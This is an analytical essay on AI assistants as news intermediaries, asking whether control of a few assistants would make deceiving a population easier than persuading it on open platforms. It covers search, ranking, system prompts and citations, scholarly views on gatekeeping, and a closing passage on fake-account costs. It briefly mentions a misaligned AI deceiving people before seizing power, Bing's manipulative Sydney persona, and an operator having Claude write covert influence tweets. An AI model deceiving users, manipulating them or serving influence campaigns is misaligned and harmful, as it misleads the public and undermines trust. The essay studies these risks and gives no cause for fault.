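# AI assistants as news intermediaries, and whether a few of them could control what people see

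## How an AI assistant answers a question about the news

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its ordinary results. The best-known example, Google's AI Overviews, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Both are news intermediaries, which are services that stand between a news organisation and its audience and affect what the audience sees. Newsagents, search engines and social networks are news intermediaries too, but they mostly pass on headlines and articles that journalists wrote, while an assistant writes a new text.

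A few companies run most AI assistants, so the assistants could be a chokepoint, meaning a point that so much information passes through that whoever controls it can change what many people see at once. A country's only printing works would be a chokepoint for its newspapers. On an open platform, such as a social network, many parties can publish and reply to one another in public. For example, an opposition economist can reply underneath a minister's post within the hour. The question is whether control over a few assistants would make it more feasible to deceive a population than to persuade it on open platforms. That depends largely on how assistants produce answers, because several parties influence each one.

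### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone in Manchester asks an assistant on a December evening, "What happened in the pension vote today?" The vote is invented, but the steps the assistant takes to answer are the ones that companies and researchers describe.

An assistant may or may not search the web before answering. Its language model learned from text that stops at some date. For Claude Opus 5, that date is the end of May 2026, according to *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives the model. Without a search, the model has no information about a vote that December. Anthropic lets the model request a search when a question seems to need one, so the company's training largely determines how readily it searches. For the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts to see whether they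 triggered a search. ChatGPT users can request a search themselves, but in workplace and school accounts, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allows search to be turned off for a whole group, even for members who ask for it.

AI assistants answer questions about the news much less accurately when they don't search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February 2026. With search on, the best four models got more than 90% right. Without search, accuracy on the questions about the United States and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still chose the right option 51 to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing, because many of the stories had begun before the models' training ended. An assistant without search can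 therefore give plausible answers about today's news based on information that is months old.

If the assistant searches, it first rewrites the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then search for one particular drug and a conference. Google calls a similar step "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. The model company designs the rewriting, but the user's settings also affect it. ChatGPT can add an approximate location and, if memory is on, facts from earlier conversations, so when a vegan asks about restaurants, it can search for vegan ones. Claude's memory is on by default in consumer plans, though Anthropic's *Release notes* state that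 it leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user includes them.

Changing how an assistant rewrites a question changes what the search can find. The assistant might turn the question from Manchester into "pension bill vote result". If it added "government victory" without telling the user, the results would favour one side even if the search engine and the newspapers worked exactly as before.

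The assistant sends the rewritten queries to a search index, a stored and sorted copy of part of the web. Google uses its own index, while ChatGPT uses several. In September 2026, Peec, a marketing-analytics company, traced ChatGPT's results to OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers, some of which copy news results from Google. Peec reconstructed this list partly from technical traces in ChatGPT's traffic. One supplier can also serve several assistants. Huang reported in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search* that Brave, a company known for its web browser, sold access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere. A supplier in that position, whose name few of the assistants' users would know, could remove a page from several assistants at once, unless they had another way to find it.

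Publishers also decide part of this step. A news site can block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT must then rely on another source's account of the story. A publisher can also supply its articles directly, as OpenAI described when it launched ChatGPT search with partners such as Reuters and Le Monde. In June 2026, Google began testing a setting that lets a site opt out of its AI features without changing its rank in ordinary search. In Britain, the competition regulator's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective control of this kind.

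An index holds far more pages on a subject than a model will read, so software ranks them and the model reads a few from the top. Engineers call the searching and reading together retrieval. Google ranks pages with the core ranking systems of its search engine, while OpenAI says only that it weighs "multiple factors" to find relevant and reliable information. A business that builds a service on Claude can limit searches to approved sites or block particular ones, according to Anthropic. Readers who use Google can mark preferred sources to see them more prominently.

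An AI assistant's answer to a news question depends mostly on the pages it retrieves. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their test by cause, using three language models as judges. In 39% of cases the assistant had found nothing adequate, and in another 33% it had used a page on the right topic with different details. It misread the correct page in only 3%. One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the models found English-language pages that gave 10 to 12% and answered from those. Nobody had planted these pages, but the pattern suggests that someone who controlled how pages are ranked could change many answers without touching the model. They could not change all of them, since in 8% of the errors the model had overridden the retrieved page with its own prior beliefs or reasoning.

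The model then writes the answer, which the model company can influence through training and the system prompt. Training shapes the model's general habits. Anthropic, for instance, rewards Claude during training for responses that fit a set of written character traits, some of them about political neutrality. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives an assistant, usually out of users' sight. A company can edit it without retraining the model, and Anthropic reports that the prompt can make "a substantial difference" to Claude's political answers.

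The prompt for Claude Opus 5 shows how directly a company can shape what its assistant says about the news. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. Opus 5 had finished training by then, so Anthropic wrote the dates into the prompt. It told the model to confirm the suspension if asked, offer no personal opinion on the controls, point users to the company's own statement, and look for newer information where it could search. The notice is candid, but a false one would have been as easy to write and would have applied in every conversation under that prompt, though a web search might have contradicted it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a prompt more contentiously when it instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,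 2025) reported.

Outsiders can read some of these instructions. Of the five leading systems that Suzgun and colleagues tested, only Grok and Claude had published their default prompts in a form the researchers could quote. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Anthropic still does not publish the separate blocks containing the rules on web search and citation, which matter most for a news question. This evidence is only suggestive, because Willison learned of the blocks from Claude's own description of its instructions.

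The last step is adding citations, the links that let a reader check the answer. The model company decides how to display them, and it can change what the reader can verify without changing the answer's text. Suzgun and colleagues asked every model to cite its sources, and between 85 and 98% of answers had at least one link, depending on the model. Models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Even a perfect set of links would cover only the pages that the answer used, so it would not show the reader in Manchester which reports the ranking left out.

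### What the reader sees, and what other people see

Older news intermediaries hide part of their selection as well, but they hide different parts.

| | What the reader can see of the selection | Do others see the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | The whole edition and the prominence of each story; dropped stories show only by comparison with rival papers | Yes, everyone who buys that edition |
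| Search results page | A ranked list of named outlets, with the lower-ranked ones a scroll away | Largely, with differences by place and user |
| Social feed | Posts, their authors and public replies; the ranking rule stays hidden | No, but others can usually open the same post and answer it |
| AI assistant | A finished text and some links; the queries and the rejected pages stay mostly out of view | No; each user gets a separate answer in private |

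In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Fang distinguishes platforms, which ranked and distributed other people's work, from AI intermediaries, which interpret that work and recompose it into an answer that the user never needs to leave. Fang concludes that an AI intermediary has, in a functional sense, "editorial agency". It does resemble an editor in its power to select, but a newspaper's readers all see the same page, so a rival or an angry reader can point to a sentence on it. The answer about the pension vote appears on only one screen in Manchester, with no place for public replies.

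Suzgun and colleagues found that each model drew on its own pool of sources for the same questions, which no user could notice from a single conversation. Researchers can study such differences by asking many questions and recording the links. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, did this with 504 answers from three assistants on 24 topics. They found that the assistants showed fewer distinct outlets than Google News, though for one of the three the gap was not statistically significant. This method shows which outlets the assistants select, but the reasons for the selection are known only inside the companies.

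A simpler check for an ordinary reader is to ask somewhere else. Economists call regular use of more than one competing service multi-homing, and use of only one service single-homing. Someone who asks both ChatGPT and Gemini questions every week is multi-homing, and might notice that only one of them mentioned the government's defeat.

### Persuasion, deception and the question between them

Persuasion means changing what someone thinks by argument or appeal, whether the content is true or false. A union that posts a video on why a pension bill would hurt nurses is trying to persuade. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief by saying something false, leaving facts out or choosing facts selectively. An assistant deceives in this sense if its operator has set it up to report that the bill passed when it failed.

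Misleading people and persuading them overlap, since a campaigner can persuade with a lie. The difference is clearest when an assistant omits something. Suppose the operator instructs the assistant to leave a vote the government lost out of any account of the day in Parliament. The user then reads an accurate summary of three other debates, with no argument in it, and comes away believing that nothing went wrong for the government. People can usually tell when someone is trying to persuade them and can look for the other side, but this user has no reason to look because they never hear of the vote.

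Every summary leaves things out, and an omission is deceptive only if it is meant to create a false belief. In its published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instructs the model to describe a political candidate's background and record, and to omit the arguments of critics and supporters unless the user asks for an evaluation. Nothing in that rule is meant to mislead the user.

When several assistants are on the market, an operator who deceives people through one of them reaches only that assistant's users. In coordinated deception, someone arranges for several assistants to tell the same falsehood or leave out the same information. For example, a government might order three companies to drop the same story.

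To compare the two routes fairly, both must have the same aim, such as making most voters believe, falsely, that the pension bill passed. One route is to gain control of the assistants, at any of the steps above, and have them say it passed. The other is to persuade people on open platforms with posts, videos and advertisements, true or false, while opponents and journalists reply in public. The first route is more feasible if, for the same effort, it makes more people believe the false claim or keeps them believing it for longer before the truth gets out.

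Only deliberate control counts for this purpose. Accidental errors don't, even when they are large and affect some groups more than others. The six models tested by Suzgun and colleagues answered 79% of the questions from the BBC's Hindi service correctly, compared with 89 to 91% for the other five services, mainly because they failed to find the right Hindi article. Hindi speakers got worse information, but nobody intended this. Slow drift of opinion doesn't count either. Minici and colleagues found that one assistant's choice of outlets leaned slightly to the left of Google News and another's slightly to the right. Reading such a selection for years might change a person's politics without anyone intending to give them a false belief.

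In practice, it is hard to tell deliberate interference from an ordinary error. If the assistant tells the reader in Manchester that the bill passed, the sentence looks the same whether the search ranking favoured an outdated article or an employee ordered the result. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs evidence of what people inside the company or its suppliers did, such as edits to the prompt, search logs or staff testimony.

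## The case that a few assistants could control what people see

Because outsiders can rarely tell deliberate interference from an ordinary error, someone who deceived people through an assistant would have a fair chance of going unnoticed for a while. This is part of what gives force to the argument that control over a few assistants would mean control over what a population sees. Researchers on AI risk, media scholars and critics of the technology companies have each supplied pieces of it. In its strongest form it has five premises:

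1. A few AI assistants answer questions for very many people.
2. Whoever runs an assistant can change all of its answers at once.
3. Each user gets the answer in private, so no bystander can contradict it.
4. The answer takes the place of its sources, so an omission leaves no trace that the user can see.
5. Someone who controls the supply of facts doesn't have to win an argument about them.

The conclusion is that whoever controls the assistants could deceive a population more easily than they could persuade it on open platforms. Most writers who argue for these premises make only the weaker claim that the makers of AI models are gaining power over public knowledge. The comparison with open platforms comes only from combining their claims.

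### Where the premises come from

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the bluntest claim about reach, that "just five companies control the foundation models that increasingly mediate human experiences." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products such as assistants. Counting the companies doesn't show how many people get their news from them, and much of the writing on this point is about the future. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) quotes a 2023 prediction by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a language model would sit "on the front end of just about everything". Wihbey (2024) writes more cautiously in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that chatbots and AI agents "may" come to structure most of the places where the public gets information.

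An operator can change every answer at once because an assistant's conversations generally run on the same model and the same standing instructions. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that this power lies in alignment, the training that fits a model's behaviour to chosen values. They compare it with control of the printing press, which let a few centres package and distribute their own view of the world. They also point out that other companies build products on the same models. A slant trained into one model could therefore appear in several assistants with different names.

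Personalisation would strengthen the third premise, that each answer is private. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) repeats a warning from Mitra, who asks readers to imagine getting every online answer in the form most likely to change their political opinions. If answers varied by user in this way, a friend who asked the same question couldn't confirm what the assistant had told the user.

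The fourth premise draws mostly on the work of media scholars, who define gatekeeping as selecting and highlighting some information while filtering out the rest. They first applied the term to editors and journalists. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, extends it to AI search systems because they synthesise information and highlight particular sources. *Polistemics* (2026) likewise describes assistants as "epistemic gatekeepers" that compress the range of political information and make parts of it prominent. People who read a list of search results do some of this selecting and filtering themselves. According to *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026), AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which gives people fewer occasions to judge how far to trust what they read.

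*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) is the most useful source for the fifth premise. It distinguishes two kinds of power over information: epistemic power determines what serves as fact, and narrative power shapes how people interpret the facts. In the invented example of the pension vote that the government lost, newspapers that argue over whether the defeat matters are using narrative power. Someone who keeps the defeat out of every answer is using epistemic power, because people who rely on those answers don't know there was a defeat to argue about. This is why *The Digital Gorilla* places epistemic power "upstream" of the other kinds.

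Research on agenda-setting, or how the prominence of a subject influences public attitudes, lends the idea some support. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) applies agenda-setting to language models. It takes from Lavazza and Farina's *Generative AI as a Knowledge Distribution System* (2026) the idea that such models are an infrastructure through which knowledge reaches people at scale. *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that when only a few models distribute knowledge, a few institutions, many of them private, decide what knowledge spreads.

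### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends on how many people have no other source for the news, not just on how many use the assistants. Suppose that 30 of every 100 voters ask a controlled assistant about the pension vote, and that 20 of those 30 also watch a television bulletin that reports the result correctly. The operator is then the only source for the other ten. Misleading ten voters in a hundred could decide a close election, but it falls far short of making most voters believe that the bill passed.

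The fifth premise makes deception look easier than persuasion. Without it, the other four show only that the operator can reach a large audience discreetly, and the operator must still win that audience over like any campaigner. The fifth premise also assumes that the deceiver controls the whole supply of facts, whereas an assistant is usually one source among several, alongside television, colleagues and family. The premise is therefore only as strong as people's dependence on the assistants, which surveys and experiments would have to measure.

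The argument still holds if the second premise is only mostly true. Models sometimes override the pages they retrieve, so a change in the search ranking wouldn't reach every answer, but a change that altered nine answers in ten would be almost as useful to someone trying to deceive people. Using an assistant to deceive people would take as much work as running a network of fake accounts only if the premise failed almost completely, so that the operator had to arrange each falsehood one conversation at a time.

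Privacy and invisible omission each delay discovery, so the argument can survive the loss of one of them. If users routinely published their answers, readers would still find no false sentence in a summary that left out the vote. If assistants listed every page they had rejected, each user would still have to notice the gap alone. The argument could hold even without both premises when the deception needs to last only a day. For example, a false report the day before an election can work in full public view if the correction comes after the polls close.

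The second and third premises are also in tension. A change to every answer would reach journalists and opposition politicians, who know how the vote went. The operator could avoid this by deceiving only selected users, but would then have to pick the right users and keep two versions of the news separate. How well privacy protects a deceptive operator depends on who compares answers and how often.

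### An owner, a government or the AI system itself

The argument depends on who would be deceiving users, and much of the literature focuses on the model's owner. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) uses the example of AI tutors. Pupils have traditionally formed their view of the world from many competing people and sources. If everyone used tutors that run on a small number of models, the companies in control could decide what is "true" in a reference work that everybody uses. The paper uses this point to argue for having many parties train and own a model together.

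An owner can act quickly and with few accomplices, but reaches only the users of its own assistant and of products built on its model. Some of what these writers fear would not be deception. Peter and Devlin worry that powerful institutions will promote their own perspectives until those perspectives seem normal, and a company could do that while sincerely believing them.

A government could pressure several companies at once, so it is the most likely source of coordinated deception. *Information Access of the Oppressed* describes a US executive order against alleged "ideological biases" in AI models as an attempt to make companies conform to the Trump administration's own ideology. That is an interpretation of the order's purpose, and pressure over a model's political tone falls short of an instruction to report a false event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the more extreme possibility that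 states will nationalise the companies.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a less direct path to government control. They warn that state regulation intended to protect people from harmful cultural changes caused by AI could backfire. A state that became the main judge of acceptable expression would, they argue, gain "unprecedented power over how citizens understand and interact with the world". The protective rules would then give the government the means to deceive people.

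In the remaining version of the case, nobody orders the assistants to control what people see. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a future in which people rely on AI systems for news and analysis, and human influence over culture, the economy and the state shrinks because machines do more of the work. They stress that this needs no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". They call heavy reliance on AI for news and companionship "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer their own culture.

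Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a different company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They concede that the harm was small. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a related loop for news, in which one AI system reports a story and others take it in and spread it.

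These loops could mislead many people, but they aren't deception without an intention to mislead. An AI system that pursued its own aims could have that intention. Kulveit and colleagues mention a scenario in which a misaligned system deceives people before it seizes power, mainly to distinguish it from their own gradual scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the mechanisms on which their scenario and a similar account by Kasirzadeh depend. The owner and government versions are the relevant ones for whether someone could use assistants to deceive a population, and they don't require more capable AI.

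### Broadcasters and search engines had this power before

Broadcasters and search engines also decided what large audiences saw, so a sceptic can ask what assistants add. Yang cites some evidence for this view. Earlier audits found that news results from search engines and news aggregators leaned liberal and came largely from a small number of popular outlets. The concentration persisted whatever the user's identity or settings.

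Peter and colleagues accept much of the comparison. In their account, the mass media once had centralised authority over what the public paid attention to. Search engines, recommendation algorithms and users' own posts then dispersed that authority, and a few language models could now centralise it again. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Public Knowledge* describes the earlier part of this history similarly, saying that publishers were the gatekeepers of print until the internet let anyone publish. If this is right, an old power is returning after a period in which it was widely shared.

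As recently as 2020, the main worry was that people's attention was too scattered. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, wrote about epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes through which people produce, share and assess reliable information. They worried that hostile actors could interfere more easily than before, and that an abundance of information spread people's attention too thin. One of their recommendations was to find ways to "signal boost" reliable information. A popular assistant would be an effective way to do this, but its operator could use the same control to boost a falsehood.

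People who hold this view reply to the sceptic that assistants combine powers that earlier gatekeepers held separately. A search engine could push a newspaper's report of the pension vote down the page, but it couldn't rewrite the report. To hide the government's defeat, it would have had to demote every outlet with the result in its headline. An assistant's operator controls both the selection and the wording. A broadcaster controlled both too, but its whole audience heard the same bulletin, including the people best placed to object.

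Earlier gatekeepers were also easier to hold responsible. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), who reviewed about 200 works on journalism and AI in *FAccT-Checked*, note that print recorded editorial choices in a lasting text and tied them to identifiable people. They argue that as news organisations come to depend on platforms and AI suppliers, decisions move out of the newsroom and it becomes harder to tell who should answer for them.

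*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) applies this point to law. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires diversity in what broadcasters actually show, not just formal access to the airwaves. *Epistemic Subordination* argues that generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". This fits a slant that builds up over months of training. It fits deliberate deception poorly, because an executive who orders that the answers omit the pension vote has made a discrete decision that a court could review, if anyone found out about it.

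The number of people who have to cooperate may matter more. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states have depended on human officials, who can question or refuse orders, while a successfully controlled AI system doesn't resist out of personal conviction. To hide a lost vote, a state broadcaster needed editors, presenters and technicians to go along, and any of them could talk. With an assistant, the model writes the millions of misleading answers, though someone still has to change its instructions, and colleagues with access to them might notice.

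## The case that assistants are a weak tool for mass deception

An operator who slipped a false answer past the company's own staff would still need the public to believe it. Sceptics doubt it would, mostly because of research in political communication and cognitive science. Much of that research is about either propaganda from before AI or outsiders who use AI to produce falsehoods, so it doesn't always apply to an owner who tampers with an assistant.

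### Why audiences are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the most general account. His paper *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* argues that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, because liars could exploit anyone who believed everything. People compare a message with what they already believe and reject it if the two clash, unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. Mercier calls these habits "open vigilance" and concludes that they make people "largely immune to mass persuasion". 80,000 Hours summarises his book *Not Born Yesterday* as arguing that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. According to Harkness (2020), Mercier interprets the evidence as showing that even Nazi propaganda failed to convince most people.

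Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't panic yet*, apply this view to elections in democracies. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, yet studies of political advertising find small effects or none. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election choices was zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with little effect.

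These results cast at least as much doubt on the power of persuasion on open platforms as on the power of a controlled assistant. An advert tries to change a voter's preference, which the voter has usually held for years. An assistant that misreports the result of the invented pension vote only has to answer a factual question the user asked.

An older argument is that there is little demand for misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, a response to the first wave of alarm after ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) pointed out that falsehoods were already easy to produce, plentiful and mostly ignored. A small, very active group seeks them out, while most people read a handful of mainstream outlets. They calculated that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable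 content to shift the overall balance toward misleading content.

That argument applies poorly to a controlled assistant. Someone who asks what happened in the pension vote wants the truth but receives a falsehood anyway, so the deception doesn't depend on people wanting falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the false answers that chatbots themselves give. They expected such answers to mislead people with low online literacy, but saw no clear way this would pose a significant risk to society.

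### Users who have heard the news elsewhere

The sceptics' better argument is that people also use other sources. Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's wrong answer to the mistakes that friends, relatives and colleagues make all the time, which people handle without overhauling their politics. People also come across news they weren't looking for, online and in conversation, so one answer is less likely to settle what they think.

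People who ask assistants about the news seem especially likely to have heard it elsewhere. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that self-described "news lovers" in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey were more than twice as likely as casual consumers to use chatbots for news. In the earlier example, 30 of every hundred voters asked the controlled assistant, so fewer than ten of those 30 might depend on it alone. But people who follow the news don't necessarily have a second source for every story. Someone who reads three newspapers may still rely on an assistant to explain the fourteenth clause of a pension bill.

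Partisan loyalties also make mass deception harder. Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeated false statements by Donald Trump became more believable to Republicans and less believable to Democrats. A falsehood that divides its audience this way is unlikely to convince most voters. But Trump is openly partisan, while an assistant usually presents itself as neutral. Simon and Altay expect some users to doubt that neutrality, since many conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia as politically biased and will probably come to see language models the same way.

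### What a company would lose by lying

Sceptics also expect fear of discovery to deter companies from deceiving people. News outlets depend on their audience's trust, and Simon and Altay write that for most of them, using AI to mislead people and being exposed by competitors "would be a death sentence". They are referring to newspapers and news influencers, but the same reasoning applies to assistants. A user who learns that one assistant lied about a pension vote can easily switch to another, and a business customer can take a large contract elsewhere.

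Simon and Altay are more guarded about the companies that make the assistants. They think outsiders are unlikely to seize control of a company's system, and knew of no adversary that had gained control of, for example, Meta's recommendation algorithms. They accept that a company might manipulate its own system, to please politicians or for its own political reasons, but they expect that "all but the subtlest attempts" would be discovered and lead to a public backlash, regulation and legal action.

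Two other writers describe how a company might lose out in the market if its assistant misled people. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that AI companies compete to build the most intelligent and accurate systems, according to *Anti-social media*, a summary of his views by the news site Hvylya. An assistant that gave false answers would be a worse product. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that if models take in made-up facts, people will come to trust them less. He thinks pessimists wrongly assume that people would keep trusting models as they became less reliable.

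None of this deters a company unless somebody notices the lie and users hear about it. The exception for subtle attempts is therefore large, because omissions are subtle by nature. A company whose assistant never mentioned the government's defeat could plausibly blame a poor search.

Users also need an honest rival to switch to. If a government had pressured the companies behind every large assistant into dropping the story, switching between them would not help. The penalty also comes after the deception. A company that lied about public events month after month would probably lose a lot of revenue, but an owner who cared more about one election than about next year's revenue might accept the loss.

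### Assistants that leave people better informed

Some writers go further and expect assistants to make the public harder to deceive. Williams set out this view in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams as saying that social media helped populism less through viral fake news than by "exposing voters to widespread non-elite perspectives". Williams thinks assistants have the opposite effect, because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. They can also answer a person's particular doubts without tiring or showing the condescension that makes people resent experts.

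Williams says most people pay little attention to politics, and he expects assistants to matter only "at the margin". He thinks immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the information environment. He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own heavy use of language models, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. He also concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, and that assistants might narrow the range of views in society, according to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*.

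Fang, who argued that an AI intermediary has editorial agency, is hopeful for a different reason. Millions of people can already open a city budget or a public health study, but few can make sense of one. Fang thinks AI's distinctive contribution will be helping people understand information rather than giving them access to it. A nurse could ask an assistant what the pension bill would do to her own retirement, then ask again about the part she didn't follow. The Decoder reports that asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

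Assistants don't reliably correct a user who starts from a mistake. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, summarised by Downes, accuracy could fall to 19% when the user misremembered a detail. Models also don't seem to be inherently more persuasive when they argue for the truth. Simon and Altay relied on early evidence that models persuade by supplying facts, which would favour well-supported positions. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) has since found that people are no less susceptible to AI that misleads than to AI that informs.

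The benefits therefore depend on who runs the assistant and what they want from it. Years of good answers would build trust that a later owner, or a government putting pressure on the company, could exploit. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch, who groups AI chatbots with radio and television, where high barriers to entry gave elites and experts "a monopoly". Such barriers would keep out cranks but would also leave a would-be deceiver with fewer companies to control.

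Fang is optimistic, but describes the economic model behind most journalism as dying and calls the better future for news a market opportunity, "not an inevitability". If newsrooms close before anything replaces them, users will have fewer other reports to check an assistant against, which would weaken the sceptics' case.

### When the assistant is the only source

Most of the sceptical evidence concerns contested persuasion, in which people already hold a view and can hear the other side, whereas the argument for a chokepoint is about facts that users don't yet know. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025) formalises the common idea that people consult chatbots when they don't know an answer but expect it to exist somewhere in public. If this is right, people use assistants for the very questions on which they have the least prior knowledge to check an answer against.

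Mercier's own theory implies that a false fact of this kind could get through. On his account, people reject messages that clash with their beliefs, but a user who hasn't heard how the pension vote went has no belief about the result. A government victory might surprise the user, but surprising votes do happen, and the only other protection is to doubt the source. Yet Mercier says in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* that people given a good argument, or an authority they trust, nearly always move in the expected direction, though perhaps not far enough.

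Simon and Altay themselves give the clearest examples. People changed their beliefs almost at once when Queen Elizabeth II died and when Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022. They didn't need persuading, because they trusted journalists on such matters and the journalists agreed with one another. A parliamentary vote is the same sort of fact. The research on failed campaigns therefore gives little reason to think that people would resist a false report of a vote from a source they trusted. There is even less reason to expect vigilance to protect them from an omission, since people can only be vigilant about messages they receive.

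General suspicion of AI may not protect people much either. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A specific rebuttal reduced that influence, and a warning plus a rebuttal eliminated it. The protection came mainly from competing information, which a user with only one source doesn't have. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesizes that the qualities that make chatbots useful may bypass people's vigilance altogether.

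The sceptics can answer that this situation hardly ever arises. Simon and Altay argue that language models will persuade people only to the extent that they seem to agree with sources people already consider reliable. If an assistant reported a government victory while every news bulletin reported a defeat, people would notice the conflict by the next morning. Cunningham's model also supports the sceptics, because other people can look up an answer that is public. Facts that matter to most voters also attract reporters, so a deceiver will find it hardest to be the only source on the subjects where mass deception would be most valuable. A town whose last newspaper has closed might depend on an assistant for news of its council's decisions, but a lie about them would mislead only that town.

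This answer works well for a headline result and less well for details. Dozens of outlets would report that the pension bill had failed, but perhaps two would explain an amendment that changed the retirement age for people born in one year.

Sceptics also argue that even near-total control of the facts doesn't make people believe what they are told. *The evolution of trust*, a strategy+business review of Mercier's book, says that North Koreans go along with the propaganda to protect themselves but privately scorn it. But people can check much state propaganda against their own lives, such as claims about how well they eat. Scorn for those claims doesn't show that they would see through a false account of a vote in a distant parliament.

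The sceptics are less confident about countries without a free press. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they can't rule out worse effects elsewhere. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects AI mostly to reinforce existing habits and thinks it unlikely to change public opinion durably at scale. But it says the political effects are likely to be among the greatest where the state controls AI development, because a government could build its preferred narratives into the technology. The Decoder reports that checking sources is an especially common use of chatbots in places with low press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A government there that controlled both the newspapers and the assistants would also control a tool people use to check the news.

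## The case that open platforms remain the easier route

The third position is that open platforms remain the easier way to mislead a population, and that AI has made this easier still by cutting the cost of posts and of the false personas that publish them. Few people who want to do this have a government's power over newspapers or AI companies, but the rest can open an account on a social network and post that the pension bill passed. To control what an assistant reports about the vote, they would first have to control the company that runs it or one of its suppliers. Most of the evidence comes from researchers and companies that track covert influence campaigns, and they seldom compare those campaigns with control of an assistant.

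### What a crowd of fake accounts costs

Many platforms text a code to each new user's phone to check that the user is a person. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell a way around this check, and researchers at Cambridge track their prices on more than 500 sites. Verifying one fake account on X or Instagram cost an average of $0.10 in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At that price, verifying a thousand X accounts would cost about $100. Prices vary by country, from an average of $0.26 in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and the rules require photo ID.

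Purchases do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Vendors also sell fake engagement. Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, found with colleagues in 2022 that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical post.

Filling a verified account with posts that seem to come from a real person used to take human labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Kenya who had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

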